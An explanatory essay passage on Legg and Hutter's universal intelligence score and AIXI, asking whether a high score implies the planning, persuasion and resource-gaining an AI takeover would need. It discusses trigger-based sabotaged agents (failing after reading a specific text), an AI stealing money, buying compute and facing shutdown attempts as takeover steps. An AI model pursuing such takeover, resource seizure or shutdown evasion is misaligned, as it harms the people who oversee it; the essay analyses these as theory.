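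The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that all programs are equally likely. This is very different from assuming that all universes are equally likely, because it makes a universe with a short program much more probable. Wolpert objects that replies of this type simply assume a particular set of starting probabilities. Hutter responds that it is at least as safe to assume that the world has some structure as to assume that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts all prediction, because everyone who predicts anything has to assume something. Wolpert accepts that even testing theories on fresh data relies on an unstated assumption about which problems are likely, though nobody disputes that assumption. But the claim that the world has some structure is much weaker than the claim that each extra bit of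 program length halves an environment's probability.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) agrees that anyone who replaces the even distribution has to justify the replacement. It then asks the more basic question of why we should assign probabilities to all the possible situations in the first place.

### A decision-theoretic objection

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather not assign weights to environments without a credible basis for them. They welcome Legg and Hutter's idea of linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They say that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret in very different ways, and that however we define it, they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments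 or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also argue that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout the world. For example, particles make up planets and galaxies, organic molecules make up plants and mammals, and individual people make up families, firms and nations.

They do accept a more modest use of simplicity. A researcher may prefer simple hypotheses as tools because they take less computation or generalise better from limited data, and neither reason requires the truth to be simple.

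The charge of vagueness is their weakest objection to Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity has an exact definition once someone has chosen a reference machine. The lack of a foundation is more serious, because Hutter's proof provides one only for people who already believe that we live in the universe of a randomly chosen program.

Dominitz and Manski's main concern, missing data, shows why they distrust simple assumptions. Many survey participants refuse to report their income, and researchers often assume that they resemble the people who answer. This assumption is very simple, so Occam's razor seems to support it, but the answers cannot show whether it is true. A larger survey does not help if the same share of people refuse. Dominitz and Manski prefer to start with what the data imply on their own. If 60% of voters answer a poll and half of those support a candidate, the candidate's support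 among all voters is between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of the other 40% support the candidate. Researchers can then narrow the range with assumptions they can defend, such as a limit on how much the two groups differ.

For decisions, they describe two rules that need no probabilities. The maximin rule chooses the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. The minimax-regret rule looks at regret, which is the difference between the result of an action and the best result available in the same circumstances, and chooses the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The game with the $10 notes shows how the rules work. Suppose that the player counts death as a loss of $1 million, and consider three versions of round 13:

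| Answer | Plain game | Gun if the player says yes | Gun if the player says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $10 | −$1,000,000 | $10 |
| No | $0 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

If the player considers only the plain game, yes is obviously better. If the player also considers the version with a gun for saying yes, maximin and minimax regret both favour no, because its worst result is $0 and its greatest regret is the $10 the player would miss in the plain game. If the player then adds the version with a gun for saying no, either answer could cost $1 million. Maximin then ranks the two answers equally, and minimax regret favours yes by $10.

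So the choice depends on which possibilities the player takes seriously. Dominitz and Manski suggest that we might regard intelligence as a general ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, one that neither ignores credible information nor relies on wrong information. They concede that "realistic" and "credible" are vague too. To address this, they recommend the same approach as for surveys, which is to combine data with well-motivated assumptions and check how the conclusions change as the assumptions get stronger.

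Neither rule could rank agents if it had to cover every computable environment. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent has the same worst result, 0. Regret fails too, because some environments give the full reward only for entering a secret code at the first attempt. For any agent, there is some 50-bit code that it has almost no chance of entering, and with longer codes every agent's greatest regret gets as close to 1 as we like. Dominitz and Manski's approach therefore needs a much smaller set of environments, chosen with our world in mind. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid such a choice, because they wanted a measure with no bias towards any culture or species.

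### How simple is our world?

Our world may have low Kolmogorov complexity even though it contains galaxies, mammals and nations. A short program can print the digits of π, which look random, and a few physical laws might likewise produce everything on Dominitz and Manski's list. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics. This means that the sum for Υ includes our world, but it does not tell us how much weight our world has.

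Hutter guesses that physicists could write down the standard model of particle physics, a theory of gravity, about 20 measured constants and all the necessary mathematics in about three pages. A program that simulates the universe from these laws might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or about 16,000 bits. Hutter warns that the combined theory probably contains contradictions and that it does not predict the outcome of random events. Even so, a few pages would be very short for a description from which all of physics and chemistry follow. But an environment whose shortest program is 16,000 bits long would have a weight of only about 10^(−4,816) in Υ.

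A program that generates the universe is not enough to predict what an observer will see next. Hutter illustrates this by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program can print this string, which contains every finite binary string and therefore a complete record of our universe. But the string is useless for prediction unless we know where in it to look, and specifying the location takes about as many bits as writing out the record. Hutter therefore counts the observer's location as part of a complete theory.

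Indexing an observer's location in the physical universe seems to take few bits. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth from the planets and 33 for one person from 7 billion. These 111 bits add very little to 16,000. But to use these index numbers, a program also has to recognise stars, planets and people in a simulation made of particles and fields, and nobody has written a short definition of a person in those terms. Coordinates in space and time would avoid this problem, but the program would still have to turn the particles at that point into what an observer there sees and hears.

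The index numbers also depend on the program producing our history and no other. Most physicists understand quantum theory as truly random, in which case the laws determine only the probabilities of different histories. Specifying the actual history then takes −log₂ P bits, where P is its probability, so every event as unpredictable as a coin toss adds one bit. Hutter says that this adds huge constants to otherwise elegant theories. Even a small part of human culture could take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. If a language had 10,000 words and the form of each word were an accident worth 10 bits, the vocabulary alone would take 100,000 bits, about six times Hutter's lower figure for the laws.

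An environment in Υ may involve chance, so its program need not record the outcome of every chance event. But a program that contains only the laws of physics describes a different environment from our world. It covers every history those laws allow, and very few of those histories include the English language or the present governments of Europe. An agent's skill in dealing with that language or those governments would affect its value in that environment only in proportion to how likely they were to arise.

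Schmidhuber suggests that the accidents might not be random. The apparent noise in physics could come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Our entire history would then follow from a short program, with no extra bits needed for chance events. This hypothesis predicts that the moment at which a neutron decays, for example, must follow some simple rule that connects it with other events. Hutter notes that if physicists found the generator, they could instantly predict all the quantum events that now seem random, but nobody has found one.

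Even a complete program for the universe would hardly help an agent inside it, because the agent could not run it. Hutter expects the ten-page program to be very inefficient. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information and has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. No computer inside the universe could repeat that whole history. An agent that wants to know how a bank's staff will react to an email has to reason about people and banks, and nobody knows a short program that predicts their behaviour in a reasonable time. Dominitz and Manski's point about families, firms and nations is therefore much stronger for agents with limited time, because the length of the laws matters less to them than the length of a description they can use.

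### The speed prior

Kolmogorov complexity counts a short program as simple even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Schmidhuber's speed prior, a different set of starting probabilities, also penalises slow programs. It is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of l bits, where l is at most i, runs for 2^(i − l) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and has half the weight in the prior. As a result, the combined probability of everything that takes longer than a time t to compute is inversely proportional to t.

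Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a simpler variant, in which a program of l bits that runs for t steps has the weight 2^(−l)/t. They show that Schmidhuber's original amounts to 2^(−2l)/t, up to a constant factor, so it penalises length more heavily as well. The difference from plain simplicity weighting is easy to see with two programs that produce the same output, where the longer one is much faster:

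| Weighting | 100 bits, 2^100 steps | 130 bits, 2^20 steps | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2^(−100) | 2^(−130) | The slow one, by a factor of a billion |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^(−200) | 2^(−150) | The fast one, by a factor of 10^15 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−300) | 2^(−280) | The fast one, by a factor of a million |

Schmidhuber argues for the speed prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources. Such a programmer would use the fastest method available, and would be less likely to reach universes that take a long time to compute. Legg and Hutter note that we would not normally call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run, and they suggest the speed prior as one possible replacement for Kolmogorov complexity in a practical test.

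Speed priors can also predict well. Filan and colleagues consider deterministic sequences that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. When a predictor based on their variant is used on such a sequence, its number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the length. Speed priors are computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but Filan and colleagues prove that in general neither their variant nor the original can be computed in polynomial time.

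The speed prior may not make our universe look much less simple, because its simpler variant adds only log₂ t bits for a program that runs for t steps. If the reference machine needed one step for each of Lloyd's 10^120 operations, simulating the universe's whole history would add only about 400 bits to the 16,000 for the laws. The penalty would be far larger if an ordinary computer needed exponentially many steps to simulate a large quantum system, as it does with every known general method.

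In either case, a penalty that grows so slowly suits a programmer outside the universe who can always wait longer, but an agent inside the universe has deadlines. A forecast of tomorrow's share prices is worthless to a trader if it arrives next year, however short the program that produced it.

### Beliefs and scores

Even if Occam's razor is a good rule for forming beliefs, it may not be good for scoring competence. As Hibbard explains, when an agent tries to explain its observations, programs are possible answers, and it makes sense to prefer short ones. In Υ, the programs are the questions on the test. Longer programs pose harder questions, so Hibbard suggests that they should arguably count for more. A measure with a finite total can't keep increasing the weights forever, but it can give most of the weight to environments of any chosen complexity.

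An examiner can reward Occam's razor without giving simple questions most of the marks. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, an earlier intelligence test in which people continue or complete sequences of letters. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, so every question rewards Occam's razor. On the test's scale, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and some harder sequences have a complexity of 14. If the marks halved with each unit of complexity, the easy question would be worth 32 times as much as one of these harder ones. That weighting would make the test worse at telling strong candidates apart, but no better at rewarding Occam's razor.

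A test shouldn't always weight situations by their probability, even when the probabilities are accurate. Airlines test pilots on engine failures, although very few flights have one, because a pilot who can't handle an engine failure is dangerous. A takeover might also depend on a few rare and complicated situations, such as a negotiation or an attempt to shut the AI down.

Mistakes in the starting weights also do more harm in a score than in a belief. A predictor can recover from them, because each observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, and after enough observations the starting weights hardly matter. The weights in Υ stay fixed whatever we learn about the world, so any mistake in them remains in the score.

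Legg and Hutter treat the weights as the probabilities of environments before any observation. Υ is then the success we should expect from an agent if we know nothing about where it will operate, which is a reasonable aim for a definition that has to apply to any possible machine. The takeover premise, however, is about an AI on Earth, and we know a great deal about Earth. Someone who follows Occam's razor would discard every environment that conflicts with this knowledge, including the Two Coins Game and the playground slide. Simpler environments would still deserve more weight among the rest, but all of the rest would contain people, oceans and banks. An agent's expected success on Earth is its average over these remaining environments, which make up a tiny share of Υ. Skill in the discarded environments may still carry over to Earth, but that depends on how the agent works, and no rule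 for forming beliefs can guarantee it.

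## Does a high score guarantee planning, persuasion and gaining resources?

A high Υ does not guarantee any of these abilities. We can make almost any high-scoring agent useless in a world like ours while barely changing its score.

### An agent that stops working on Earth

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) keep the proof short by writing the score Υ(π) as V(π, ξ), the agent's expected reward in the universal mixture ξ.

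Now take a high-scoring agent, π, and choose a history, h, meaning one particular sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Build a second agent, π′, that copies π until h has occurred and then repeats a single action forever. The two agents earn the same reward unless h occurs. If it does occur, π′ loses at most 1, because no environment pays out more than that in total. Therefore

Υ(π) − Υ(π′) ≤ ξ(h)

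where ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gives to the observations and rewards in h if the agent takes the actions in h.

This probability is usually tiny. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) shows that ξ gives any string x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x contributes to that probability, but here we need an upper limit. Fixing the agent's actions also fixes the number of cycles, and the probabilities of all possible sequences of observations and rewards of that length add up to at most 1. A standard coding argument then gives any sequence with probability p a description of about log₂(1/p) bits. So if the shortest description of what the agent has observed takes n bits, even for someone who knows its actions, ξ(h) is at most a constant times 2^(−n).

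A phone photograph usually takes up a few million bytes, and part of that is random sensor noise, which no program is likely to compress. If the shortest description of one such photograph takes a million bits, an agent that stops working after it sees the photograph loses at most about 10^(−301,030) of its score.

Failing after one particular photograph would hardly cripple an agent, since it will probably never see that photograph. But a much broader trigger lowers the score almost as little. Suppose the agent stops working if the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights appears anywhere in its observations during its first trillion cycles. The text has over 10,000 characters. Legg and Hutter report that people can use their knowledge of the language and the world to compress English text to about one bit per character, so the Declaration contains roughly 10,000 bits. Allowing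 it to appear at any of a trillion positions raises its probability by a factor of about 2^40. The score then falls by around 2^(−9,960), or 10^(−3,000), up to a constant factor that depends on the agent and the reference machine.

The original agent must not have the text built in. Otherwise it might write out the text itself, and a very simple environment that repeats an agent's actions back as observations would then set off the trigger. This is not a problem for an agent that starts with no knowledge of human documents.

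A high score doesn't guarantee real-world capability. Any agent that reads widely on the internet will come across the Declaration. After that, the altered agent could not plan a journey, hold a conversation or earn money, yet its score could match the original agent's to almost 3,000 decimal places.

### A table of opening moves

A second construction needs no trigger. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score that discounts later rewards, with discount factors that have a finite sum. If two agents behave identically for the first k cycles, their values in any environment differ by at most the share of the total discount that falls after cycle k. This share approaches zero as k grows.

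Their Theorem 11 follows almost at once. For any agent, including AIXI, we can list in a table what it does after every possible history of up to k cycles. We can then build a second agent that follows the table and repeats one arbitrary action from then on. The table is finite, so a computer could run the second agent, and by making k large enough we can bring its score as close as we like to the first agent's.

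How long the table has to be depends on the discount. The next table compares the fixed factor of 0.95 with a factor of 1/i² for the reward in cycle i. Under the second, an agent looks ahead roughly in proportion to its age.

| Maximum loss of score | Cycles needed with a factor of 0.95 | Cycles needed with 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 90 | 61 |
| 1/1,000 | 135 | 608 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 270 | about 608,000 |

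The agent in the top row scores within 0.01 of AIXI. If each cycle lasted a tenth of a second, that agent would be inert after at most nine seconds, and even the most patient agent in the table would be inert after about 17 hours.

The construction also works for Legg and Hutter's original definition, which has no discount. AIXI's expected rewards add up to at most 1, so after enough cycles it has collected nearly all of them, and an agent that copies it up to that point gets nearly the same score. But the number of cycles may be enormous, because some short programs give no reward until a very distant cycle.

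The theorem shows only that a suitable table exists. No program can compute AIXI's moves in general. Even with two possible observations per cycle, a table for 90 cycles would need about 10^27 entries.

The philosopher Ned Block had raised a different objection about tables. He imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. That is a fair answer to Block, whose machine keeps giving good replies, but it doesn't help here, because an agent can no longer solve anything once it reaches the end of its table.

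### What would restore the guarantee

AIXI cannot have a defect of this kind. Every finite history has some probability under ξ, so an agent that acted badly after a history it could reach would score below the maximum. The maximum score therefore constrains behaviour on Earth, where AIXI would take the action with the highest expected reward according to ξ, updated on everything it had observed.

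The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for other agents. Suppose an agent's score is δ below the maximum. Making the agent play perfectly after h would raise its score by ξ(h) times its expected loss after h. The improved score cannot exceed the maximum, so the expected loss after h is at most δ/ξ(h). For the history that ends with the photograph, this limit is useful only if δ is below about 10^(−301,030). The agent's score would have to agree with AIXI's to more than 300,000 decimal places, and no test could establish that.

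Even AIXI is guaranteed only to do what is best according to its beliefs, which may stay wrong. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries. They construct a reference machine that exploits this. It gives about half of the starting probability to an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never gets evidence that it could depart without losing all future reward. AIXI would therefore follow the policy unless it expected very little reward from doing so, and the policy could be to do nothing at all. Leike and Hutter consider such reference machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

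An older way of comparing agents would detect the sabotage. In Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), one agent counts as at least as intelligent as another only if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high "in any circumstance". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* specifies that the comparison covers every possible history, including those that an agent's own choices would have avoided. An agent that stops working after it reads the Declaration therefore ranks below the original, however improbable the Declaration is.

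This ordering, from which Legg and Hutter derived Υ, does restore the guarantee, since an AI ranked above a person would have prospects under ξ at least as good as that person's after any history of life on Earth. But such a ranking would be very hard to show, because the two would be unranked if the person did better after even one history. Deep Blue and the table-learner are probably unranked too, since Deep Blue should do better after a history that makes clear the game is chess. Hutter asked how useful the ordering would be for agents of intermediate intelligence.

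### Recomputing the score with Earth's data

Another way to rule out the sabotage is to keep a single number but calculate it from a later starting point. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines an agent's expected reward after a given history. The calculation drops every program that would have produced a different history, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and uses them to average the agent's future reward. If the history is a large body of data about Earth, an environment that began with a weight of 10^(−4,816) can end up with one close to 1.

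The agent that stops working after the Declaration would now lose its entire score, because the Declaration would be part of the data. Someone could still make the agent fail after some further event, which would lower its score by at most the probability of that event given the data. Failing whenever anyone spoke to it would lower the score a great deal, but failing only in a situation with a one-in-a-million chance of arising would lower it by at most a millionth. A high conditional score therefore entails competence across the likely situations on Earth, taken together. It is only evidence of competence in any particular rare situation, and the decisive moments of a takeover might well be rare.

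The data must also include rewards, because the environment determines the goal. If the recorded reward is zero in every cycle, the simplest continuation is zero reward forever, and all agents get the same score in that environment. Among other goals, simple ones get the most weight, and a simple goal might be as easy as keeping a camera pointed at something dark. So conditioning on data about Earth makes the environments realistic, but it doesn't make the tasks demanding.

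In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including both Legg and Hutter, apply similar reasoning to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, whereas a finished language model has already learned from enormous amounts of text. They say AIXI should instead be compared with the model's architecture and training algorithm together, judged by average success over a whole lifetime. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one would first have to condition AIXI on the same training data. A more specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but they note that AIXI must eventually come out ahead as the set of tasks becomes broader.

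Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but lacks the adult's knowledge. They answer that dealing with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. On this view, an excellent training algorithm could have a high Υ before anyone had used it. A system would have to learn about people before it could take control from them, so the takeover premise requires an assumption about the system's data as well as its intelligence.

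Even among learning algorithms, a high score does not entail these capabilities. The agent that stops working after it reads the Declaration is also a learning algorithm, and a very good one until then. It is conditioning that supports the inference from score to capability, within the limits already described. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, and they acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They add that restricting the set of worlds would require further strong assumptions.

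### High scores earned by learning

Nobody is likely to build an agent that breaks down when it sees the Declaration. An agent with a very high Υ would probably have got its score by being good at learning, and an agent that can learn almost anything should be able to learn about Earth. On this argument, a high score is evidence that an agent can plan, persuade and gain resources, but doesn't guarantee it.

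The mathematics of prediction supports it. Suppose an ideal predictor uses ξ to predict a sequence of bits drawn from a computable probability distribution μ. For each bit, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, and square it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an upper limit of ½ ln 2 × K(μ), plus a constant, for the expected sum of these squares over all time. That is about 0.35 for each bit of μ's complexity. If μ took a million bits to describe, the sum would be at most about 350,000, even for an hour of uncompressed video, which contains hundreds of billions of bits. A good enough general predictor would therefore make nearly all of its mistakes early.

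*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that no comparable bound can hold for agents that act, and an example from Leike and Hutter shows why. In one environment, the agent's first choice between two actions decides whether it receives the full reward forever or none at all. Swapping the effects of the two actions creates a second environment that looks the same before the agent acts, so no agent can be sure of success in both. Being good at learning from mistakes doesn't help an agent if its first mistake is final. Some steps in a takeover would carry this risk, because people who catch an AI stealing money may not give it another chance.

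How an agent learns also matters. Consider one that lists every environment program of up to 30 bits, drops those that its observations contradict, and plans with the rest. There are about two billion strings of that length or shorter, so a computer could store the list. This agent would learn a great many simple environments very quickly, and it might score well on many reference machines. But given a camera feed, its best program might predict little more than that each point in the picture will look like the one next to it. Each extra bit doubles the size of the list, so the same method could never reach programs of 1,000 bits, and the agent could not learn our world even though it is a general learner with no sabotage in its design.

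A high score is therefore better evidence if we know that the agent's method keeps working as environments become more complicated, which we can't learn from the score alone.

### Planning

Legg and Hutter's playground slide shows that Υ rewards planning, since only an agent that looks beyond its next reward learns to climb.

To see how much foresight this kind of environment requires, suppose the agent has to climb several times in a row before it can slide. As in the original, sliding earns sixteen times as much as resting, and all rewards halve with each cycle. The rewards below are in units of the reward for sliding in the first cycle.

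| Climbs needed | Reward for climbing and sliding | Reward for resting over the same cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.121 |

With four or more climbs, an agent does better by staying at the bottom. The halving rewards keep the total below 1, but they also make distant goals worth too little to pursue.

Other simple environments reward much longer plans. One might give no reward until the agent reaches the top of a 1,000-rung ladder, then give the full reward of 1. If the agent rests on the way, it is sent back to the bottom. The environment's program has to include the number of rungs, but even very large numbers can have short descriptions, so there is no limit to how far ahead a simple environment can require an agent to plan.

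The plan for the ladder is still trivial, because an agent can reach the top without foresight by trying each of its actions a million times in a row. If the right action at each rung were set in advance by a coin toss, both the plan and the environment would be complicated, because the environment's program would have to contain all the tosses. In a simple deterministic environment with a fixed number of cycles, the best plan always has a short description, because a short program can find it by trying every sequence of actions. Running that program may take an enormous amount of computation.

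Υ does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it means that an agent that took a thousand years over each move would have the same Υ as one that made the same moves at once. The slow agent could not plan anything on Earth, where the situation would have changed long before it acted, so a high Υ does not guarantee real-world planning even in an agent that no one has sabotaged.

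Success in one environment doesn't show that an agent can plan, either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that in any single deterministic environment, an agent that ignores its observations can earn as much as any other agent by repeating the actions that agent would take there. Only success in many environments that require different actions shows that an agent works out what to do.

A high Υ does require that kind of success, so it is better evidence for planning than for persuasion or gaining resources. A method of searching through possible futures can work for a ladder, a board game or a business, but the quality of its plans depends on how accurately it models each one. A high score therefore supports agentic planning, one of Carlsmith's conditions, much more than it supports strategic awareness, another of them, which requires a model of people and power in our world.

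### Persuasion

Persuasion can earn reward only in an environment that contains someone to persuade. That party has to control something the agent needs, and what the agent communicates has to affect the party's choices through something like beliefs or wants. The man with the $10 notes controls the money and reacts to what the player says, but he follows a fixed rule about "yes" and "no", and no argument could make him put the gun away. As with a vending machine, an agent can learn to deal with him by learning how he responds, without persuading him of anything.

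Fairly simple environments can contain better candidates. The table-learner is a simple program, so a slightly longer program can describe an environment that includes it as a second player. Suppose the table-learner has two buttons, one of which gives our agent a reward, and our agent can send it a reward in each cycle. If our agent rewards the table-learner only for pressing the useful button, it will soon press that button about 95% of the time. A high-scoring agent would probably discover this and use rewards to influence the other learner. This is a social skill, though it is closer to training an animal than to persuading a person.

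People take far more bits to describe. To persuade them, an agent normally has to use their language, and the vocabulary alone might take 100,000 bits. Skill that helps only with speakers of one such language can therefore add no more than about 2^(−100,000) to Υ, up to a constant factor, however many environments include those speakers. People also remember who has lied to them, share information and question a stranger's motives. A general ability to work out what others know and want would add more to Υ, because it could help with many kinds of agent. Nobody has calculated the total weight of the environments where this ability matters, though some researchers have deliberately included other agents in their test environments.

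Genewein and colleagues point out that the set of all computable tasks includes every computable cooperative task, and conclude that maximising Υ would not, in principle, produce a superintelligence that could cope only with a world without other agents. This holds for an agent that reaches the maximum. But cooperative tasks involving human beings carry so little weight that an agent could fail all of them and lose almost none of its score. Genewein and colleagues accept that, in practice, building a highly cooperative system would take careful design of its training and testing.

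AIXI can't consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. The standard theory therefore doesn't explain how two agents of the highest intelligence would bargain, although a recent extension reportedly allows such agents to reason about one another. People may well be computable, in which case AIXI could model them.

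A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can persuade people. It would be stronger evidence if the agent had also learned from a large amount of human conversation, but much of the evidence would then come from that learning rather than from the score.

### Resources

The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* argues that Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", covers too much. Money, physical strength, charisma and friends in high places all greatly increase a person's ability to do this, but we do not usually count any of them as intelligence.

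A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, and that reasoning ability is the only thing an agent brings to every environment. The author was not convinced, because a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone in any country between 1900 and 2020, which seems like a wide range. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps much less often, yet people usually treat factual knowledge as part of intelligence. A person's strength and charisma also seem to belong to the person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body.

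The commenter answered that Υ evaluates learning algorithms. One algorithm could be more charismatic than another, because it had social skills built in or could learn them more easily, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger. The author then accepted that the definition works with these background assumptions, but pointed out that Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions does not mention them.

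The commenter is right mathematically. Formally, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so its money, muscles and internet connection all belong to the environment. If we give the agent a billion dollars, we move it from an environment μ to a richer one, μ₊. The money is worth V(π, μ₊) − V(π, μ), which compares one agent in two environments, whereas skill is worth V(π, μ) − V(π′, μ), which compares two agents in one environment. A change in wealth doesn't affect Υ, because Υ already includes both the rich environment and the poor one. With charisma, the agent chooses the right words, but a pleasant voice is part of the environment.

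The author is right that this division is less natural for people, and it may be hard to draw for AI systems too. More computing power lets a system examine more plans before it acts. This is a gain in intelligence if we count the computer as part of the agent, but a gain in resources if we count it as a possession. An AI that used stolen money to buy computing power would gain resources and change its own Υ at the same time.

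Skill at gaining resources is a property of the agent, and simple environments can test a basic form of it. Climbing the slide is already a small investment. In a slightly richer game, the agent might start with one token and choose each cycle whether to spend its tokens for reward or plant them to double their number. To score well, it would have to learn to invest first and spend later. Doing so would be evidence that the agent would see the use of money. But nobody else owns the tokens in this game. Most valuable things on Earth have owners who guard them, sue over them and compete for more, so gaining resources usually depends on persuasion, trade or force.

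Gaining resources also depends on where the agent starts. Two copies of the same program have the same Υ, even if one has access to a company's bank accounts and data centres and the other runs on a computer with no network connection. The first might already have most of what it needs, while the second would have to persuade someone to connect it before it could earn anything. A takeover premise stated in terms of Υ therefore needs either an assumption about the AI's starting position or a further claim that enough skill would make up for almost any starting position.

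## What happened when the score was estimated for machines and people?

No computer can calculate Υ exactly, but a tester can estimate it by drawing environments at random and averaging an agent's results.

### Agents in random programs

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), runs agents in random BF programs. An agent's score is the unweighted average of its results, because short programs are already sampled more often. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's chance of selection, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

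In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes two symbols on another, first the reward and then the observation. A program of three instructions can read the latest action and write it out twice, so the action determines the reward. If there are five symbols, the agent earns most by always choosing the highest. Legg and Veness also ran each program with the rewards reversed, which would make the lowest symbol the best choice in this example. An agent that acts at random therefore averages zero on a scale from −100 to +100.

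The test adds up rewards differently from the definition. Υ limits the total reward to 1, but nobody can tell whether a random program will respect that limit. Discounting later rewards would solve the problem, but it would give the least weight to the last cycles, when an agent has learned the most. So Legg and Veness used episodes of fixed length in which every cycle counts equally.

They tested six agents on a five-symbol version of BF, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest agent, MC-AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order:

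| Place | Agent | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI: learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Basic Q-learning: keeps a table of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation |
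| 5 | Freq | Ignores observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward |
| 6 | Random | Chooses at random |

Shorter episodes gave the agents less time to learn and lowered their scores. Their ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learned slowly and needed long episodes to rank first. Giving MC-AIXI more simulated futures to consider in each cycle consistently raised its score.

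Legg and Veness considered the test a success because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They acknowledged that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. The check is rather weak because AIXI has the highest possible Υ by definition, so a good approximation of AIXI ought to do well on a good approximation of Υ. The results show that the sampling works, but the study did not compare the scores with success at any practical task.

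Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. His results agreed well with the originals for Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning, but not for MC-AIXI. In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, a talk given while the work was under way, Vadinský (2016) reported that in the longest episodes the four simpler agents scored about one point lower than originally, and MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower. In episodes of 1,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original study.

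The original settings for MC-AIXI were unknown, so Vadinský tried 840 combinations. In the longest episodes, group averages ranged from about 27 to 52, a much larger spread than the discrepancy with the original study. How far the agent looked ahead made the most difference. Versions that considered only the next cycle averaged 39.8, while those that looked two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. This supports the claim that Υ rewards planning, though most of the gain seems to have come from looking two cycles ahead instead of one.

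The reproduction also contradicted one of the original findings. Legg and Veness had changed the number of symbols, and with it the number of actions an agent can choose from, to 2, 10 and 20, and reported qualitatively the same results. In Vadinský's runs, the ranking of the agents changed. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's fell most. The agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to five actions. Even so, a ranking that changes when agents have 20 possible actions instead of five is a poor guide to the real world, where an agent can choose among vastly more.

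Vadinský concluded that the test seems reliable but that its environments may not yet be complex enough. The talk had listed several kinds of sampled program that did not distinguish well between agents, including some that set the reward at random and some that replace the agent's action with a random symbol. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

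### People against Q-learning

Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether people's Υ is very high. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested people and a Q-learning program in the same small environments, and the people did no better than the program.

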